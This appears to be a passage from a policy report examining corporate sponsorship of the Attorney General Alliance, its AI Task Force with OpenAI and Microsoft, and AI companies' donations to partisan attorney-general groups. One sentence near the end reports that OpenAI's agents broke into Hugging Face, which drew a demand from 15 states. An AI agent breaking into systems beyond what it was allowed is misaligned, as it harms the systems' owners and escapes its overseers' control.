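Jackson signed the letter, but Utah is not among the signatories. (The "AG Brown" in Washington State's announcement is Nick Brown, that state's attorney general.) Derek Brown had already opposed federal preemption, so the last demand is unlikely to be why he didn't sign. He may have disliked the call for broad federal regulation, or he may not have signed in time.

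Other Republicans were missing besides Brown. Oklahoma was the only state on the list with a Republican attorney general, compared with about ten on the letter to xAI, so the coalition was only barely bipartisan. Attorneys general in both parties readily sign letters about deepfakes and children, and the task force will probably find it easier to agree on safeguards on those issues than on how companies should test their most powerful models.

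## Does company money compromise the work?

Companies provide most of the AGA's money, and paying gives their lawyers and lobbyists time with attorneys general. No public evidence shows that this has changed a decision about AI. Attorneys general have sued many of the AGA's sponsors, and several have investigated or sued OpenAI since it joined the AI Task Force. But those lawsuits can't show whether friendly contact has led an office to drop a different case or settle it for less money, and the AGA publishes too little for outsiders to find out.

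### Where the money comes from

The AGA files its Form 990, the annual tax return for American nonprofits, under CWAG's name. The latest covers the year to June 2025. ProPublica's *Conference Of Western Attorneys General*, an entry in a database of these returns, shows revenue of $12.5 million for that year, slightly less than the year before but nearly twice as much as in 2021. Almost 90 percent came from "program services," a category that doesn't separate companies' sponsorship from states' membership dues.

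Dues must be a small part of the AGA's revenue. Delaware paid $6,500 in 2025, according to WHYY's *‘Junket to play with giraffes’*, and Alaska pays about $10,000. *How Taxpayers Bankroll Luxury Travel for State AGs and Family Members* (Lucas, 2025) reports a figure of $18,000 from Maryland records. Even if all 51 members paid $18,000, dues would come to about $920,000, or 7 percent of the total. The US State Department has paid for the AGA's work in Mexico, but most of the rest probably comes from sponsors.

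Older figures are consistent with this. Sponsors provided nearly $5 million in 2021, or 70 percent of the AGA's funding, while states paid $470,000, according to an audit described in CBS News Colorado's *Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser attends lavish event in Hawaii*. The AGA collected nearly $27 million in sponsorship between 2019 and 2023, according to CNN's *Corporate interests pay for luxury foreign trips* (2025).

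According to the Attorney General Alliance's sponsorship brochure for 2023, a company that paid $20,000 could fill three places at events during the year, and one that paid $150,000 could fill 30. Bigger sponsors could also suggest speakers, propose working groups and white papers, and receive invitations to exclusive events. The AGA still requires sponsorship from those who want to take part in its meetings, according to its *Sponsorship* page. NAAG charges companies a fee to attend but doesn't make them join, as Orrick's *State Attorneys General Events* explains.

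More than 200 organisations sponsored the AGA in 2023. They included Kelley Drye, Orrick, Troutman Pepper and WilmerHale, law firms whose briefings are among the main public sources on what happens at AGA meetings. The briefings may well be accurate, but these firms have little reason to criticise an organisation that gives them access to attorneys general. Troutman Pepper's *State Attorneys General Association Meetings* tells clients that the firm's lawyers attend such meetings to develop "relationships with key decision-makers." The sponsors also included firms that sue companies, such as Edelson and Cohen Milstein, so not all of them want weaker enforcement.

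In the year to June 2023, the AGA spent about $10 million, more than $6 million of it on travel, conferences, meetings and events, according to ABC News' *About half of US state AGs went on France trip*. In late 2023, about a dozen attorneys general travelled to South Africa at the AGA's expense, along with company representatives, for a programme that included a safari and wine tours. For a trip to Normandy in 2024, the AGA offered each attorney general a $15,000 flight allowance. The Normandy schedule had four hours of business meetings and more than two days of ceremonies and sightseeing, according to KTOO's *Alaska’s attorney general flew to South Africa and France* (2025).

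### What the critics say

Chris Toth made the best-known criticism in a letter he wrote when he retired as NAAG's executive director in June 2022. Axios' *State AGs' corporate cash cow* (2022) quotes it at length. Toth called the AGA "overwhelmingly dependent on corporate and lobbyist money" and said it seemed to exist only to give corporations and lobbyists access to attorneys general. When the AGA pays for an attorney general's flight and hotel room, Toth wrote, "some portion of that is coming from someone you are investigating or suing."

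Toth had led a competing organisation, and the letter named no company or investigation. NAAG's president at the time, Tom Miller of Iowa, said that Toth spoke only for himself and that both organisations played important roles. Two years later NAAG co-sponsored the Normandy trip.

The argument doesn't depend on Toth's motives, though. Toth later told CBS News Colorado that anyone would object if their lawyer accepted things from the person they were suing. An attorney general's client is the public, and a client could reasonably object even if the lawyer went on to win, because the client can't see what the lawyer might have done otherwise.

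Toth also complained that an advocate for opioid survivors, who could once attend the meetings by paying the same fee as everyone else, was now "locked out." Tom Jones of the American Accountability Foundation similarly told KTOO that people who want tougher scrutiny of companies can't afford tens of thousands of dollars a year to spend time with attorneys general in Normandy.

Jones's group is conservative and argues that companies use the AGA to push liberal policies in private. It also obtained many of the documents behind the CNN and WHYY stories, so the stories are not fully independent investigations. CNN did confirm details in the records itself.

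The AGA's Cannabis Project may be the closest precedent for its AI work, because it also brings attorneys general together with an industry whose rules are changing quickly. CBS News Colorado found that the agenda for the AGA's 2021 conference in Maui had a full day of cannabis panels with industry advocates and no opponents. According to Toth, the industry helped pay for the project, and a Colorado assistant attorney general who helped regulate cannabis ran it. An attorney general could have learned a lot from those panels and still come away with a one-sided view.

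### How the AGA and its members reply

Tania Maestas, the AGA's deputy director, told CNN that the organisation has nothing to do with its members' lawsuits and doesn't take direction from companies. "By being in the same room or the same location, that's not influence," she said. She also pointed to the AGA's legal training and said that many speakers come from groups that have never given it money. She told CBS News Colorado that academics and nonprofits attend free, but didn't name any that had. Kelley Drye reported that Jim Steyer, who runs the nonprofit children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, later appeared with Torrez at the 2026 annual meeting.

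Attorneys general also say they need to learn from industry. Cynthia Coffman, a Republican former attorney general of Colorado, told CBS News Colorado that even the brightest attorneys general couldn't have taught the AGA's seminar on cryptocurrency. Companies had told her that they improved their compliance after hearing what attorneys general expected. The same defence applies to AI developers, but it justifies inviting them to speak, not having them pay for the event or the officials' travel.

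Delaware's Kathy Jennings, a Democrat, defended the trips mainly as a way to get to know Republicans. She told WHYY that Delaware had been easy to ignore in the opioid negotiations until she "pushed [her] way into the room," and that a relationship formed through the South Africa trip led to work with Mississippi's Lynn Fitch on human trafficking. This benefit also comes from attorneys general meeting one another, which they could do without sponsors.

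Treg Taylor, the AGA's chair at the time, told KTOO that knowing company officials had helped attorneys general resolve problems without "long, nasty and expensive" litigation. This may be good for everyone, because consumers get help sooner when a company fixes a fault after a phone call than when it fights for six years. But it is also close to what worries the critics, because the public usually can't judge a problem that two acquaintances settled privately, as it could by reading a lawsuit.

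Taylor conceded that the AGA might have to change "those types of trips" if the trips stopped attorneys general from using what the alliance offers. Orrick's calendar still listed two international delegations for 2026, one in spring and one starting on November 30.

### The lawsuits against sponsors

Taylor and Jennings both responded to the criticism by pointing to their record. "Look at my record and show me where we've been pulling punches," Jennings told WHYY, citing Delaware's lawsuits against Meta, Amazon and Google.

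Amazon is a good test because it paid so much. In 2021 the AGA listed it in a sponsorship tier that required $500,000. In September 2023, 17 states and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it illegally maintained a monopoly, which Amazon denies. The sponsorship clearly didn't prevent the lawsuit. The socialising continued, though. Two months later, the attendee list for the South Africa trip included a senior member of Amazon's public policy team, and CNN found text messages suggesting that several attorneys general involved in the lawsuit had also accepted invitations.

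Pfizer's political action committee reported giving the AGA about $3 million between roughly 2013 and 2022. States have sued Pfizer over drug prices, and Texas sued it in 2023 over its claims about its Covid vaccine. Meta and Snap, which Torrez is suing, sponsored the AGA in 2023.

These cases show that sponsors don't buy immunity, but they are much weaker evidence about whether sponsorship kept attorneys general from bringing other cases. Asked whether settlements with sponsors could have been higher, Toth said, "Perhaps. Perhaps not." Colin Provost, a political scientist at University College London who studies attorneys general, told the Associated Press that it is hard to prove a corrupting influence and that companies don't necessarily get what they hope for.

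A New York Times investigation by Lipton described a case where lobbying worked. A lawyer for the maker of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink, approached Chris Koster, then Missouri's attorney general, about an investigation that Koster said he didn't know of. Koster phoned his office and by the end of the weekend had ordered his staff to pull out of it. The lawyer's firm had courted Koster at dinners and conferences and contributed to his campaigns. A list of lawsuits would miss this kind of decision, though the case isn't evidence against the AGA.

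Attorneys general can reduce this risk themselves by declining to meet companies under investigation. Oregon's Ellen Rosenblum did this when such a company approached her at a CWAG conference in Maui, before the AGA existed, according to a spokesperson quoted by HuffPost. The AGA could make this a rule for all attorneys general.

### Which AI companies pay?

Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and the facial recognition company Clearview AI all sponsored the AGA in 2023. Microsoft executives had also joined an AGA trip to China in 2019, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *How Top Companies Bankrolled a Qatari Influence Op*.

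OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not on the 2023 list. The AGA doesn't appear to have published a later one, so it is unclear whether OpenAI sponsors it now or whether Microsoft still does. The AGA requires companies to sponsor it if they want to attend meetings, which might suggest that OpenAI pays, but the AGA could easily have made an exception for task force partners.

More recent figures exist for the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) and the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA), partisan groups that help elect attorneys general and are separate from the AGA. The table combines the AGA's 2023 list with donations from January 2025 to mid-2026, as reported by Moore (2026) in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*.

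| Company | AGA sponsor in 2023 | Given to DAGA | Given to RAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Microsoft | Yes | $52,500 | None reported |
| Google | Yes | $300,000 | At least $250,000 |
| Meta | Yes | $205,000 | $200,000 |
| Amazon | Yes | $280,000 | At least $125,000 |
| Anthropic | No | None reported | $250,000 |
| xAI | No | $25,000 | None reported |

OpenAI made its first gift to DAGA in April 2025, when Jennings co-chaired the group. That October, after pressing for changes, Jennings and California's Rob Bonta approved OpenAI's plan to become more like an ordinary for-profit company. The timing doesn't show that the gift affected the decision, and OpenAI gave RAGA the same amount in May, although it didn't need any Republican's approval. Still, a voter who worries about AI companies' influence on attorneys general should probably look at DAGA and RAGA before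 the AGA, because their spending affects who holds the office.

### Is the task force independent of its partners?

Microsoft received letters from attorneys general about deepfakes and chatbots in August 2025 and joined the task force in November. It may have joined to befriend the officials who were pressuring it, or because the pressure persuaded it to cooperate, and the order of events fits both explanations.

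Federal preemption is a better test, because the partners and the co-chairs wanted different things. OpenAI was among the companies calling for national AI standards, according to Carrier Management (2025). Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million to a political network that wants Congress to override state AI laws. Jackson and Brown nevertheless led a letter against preemption soon after launching the task force with OpenAI. This is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't control them. However, preemption would take power from attorneys general, so they had their own reasons to resist it, and they have less at stake in the wording of a voluntary safeguard.

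OpenAI has had a difficult year with attorneys general since it joined. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue it, alleging that the company hid safety risks. The same month, a coalition led by New York's Letitia James demanded documents on subjects including OpenAI's treatment of minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating and would "engage constructively," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

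The Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. OpenAI must give the date, place and participants of any meeting it is required to identify. The public has less information than that about the task force's own work since January.

Jackson has also criticised both partners. He was one of four leaders of the August 2025 letter on chatbots, which went to both, and he signed the September 2026 letter on frontier AI. Brown did not sign the September letter, but almost no Republicans did, so his absence is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence. The reporting on luxury travel is also weak evidence about the co-chairs, because the South Africa and Normandy trips took place before either of them became an attorney general.

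None of these 2026 investigations and lawsuits is about Microsoft. Its products may have given attorneys general less cause for complaint, or a long relationship may have helped it. Outsiders have no good way to tell.

Criticism of the task force itself is hard to find, whether from consumer groups, child safety groups or people who want lighter regulation. The nearest example is about OpenAI's restructuring. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to reopen California's agreement with the company, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition says Bonta accepted too little in the deal, which failed to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission and charitable money. It doesn't allege that donations influenced him. The task force could also accept too little from AI companies, even without sponsors'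 money.

The task force would be better protected against that if critics of the companies helped write the safeguards. The Attorney General Alliance (AGA) calls the task force a "multi-sector effort," so it could include them. The AGA could also publish its current sponsors and say whether either partner pays it. People could then compare the safeguards with what the companies funding the AGA wanted, though the conflict of interest would remain.
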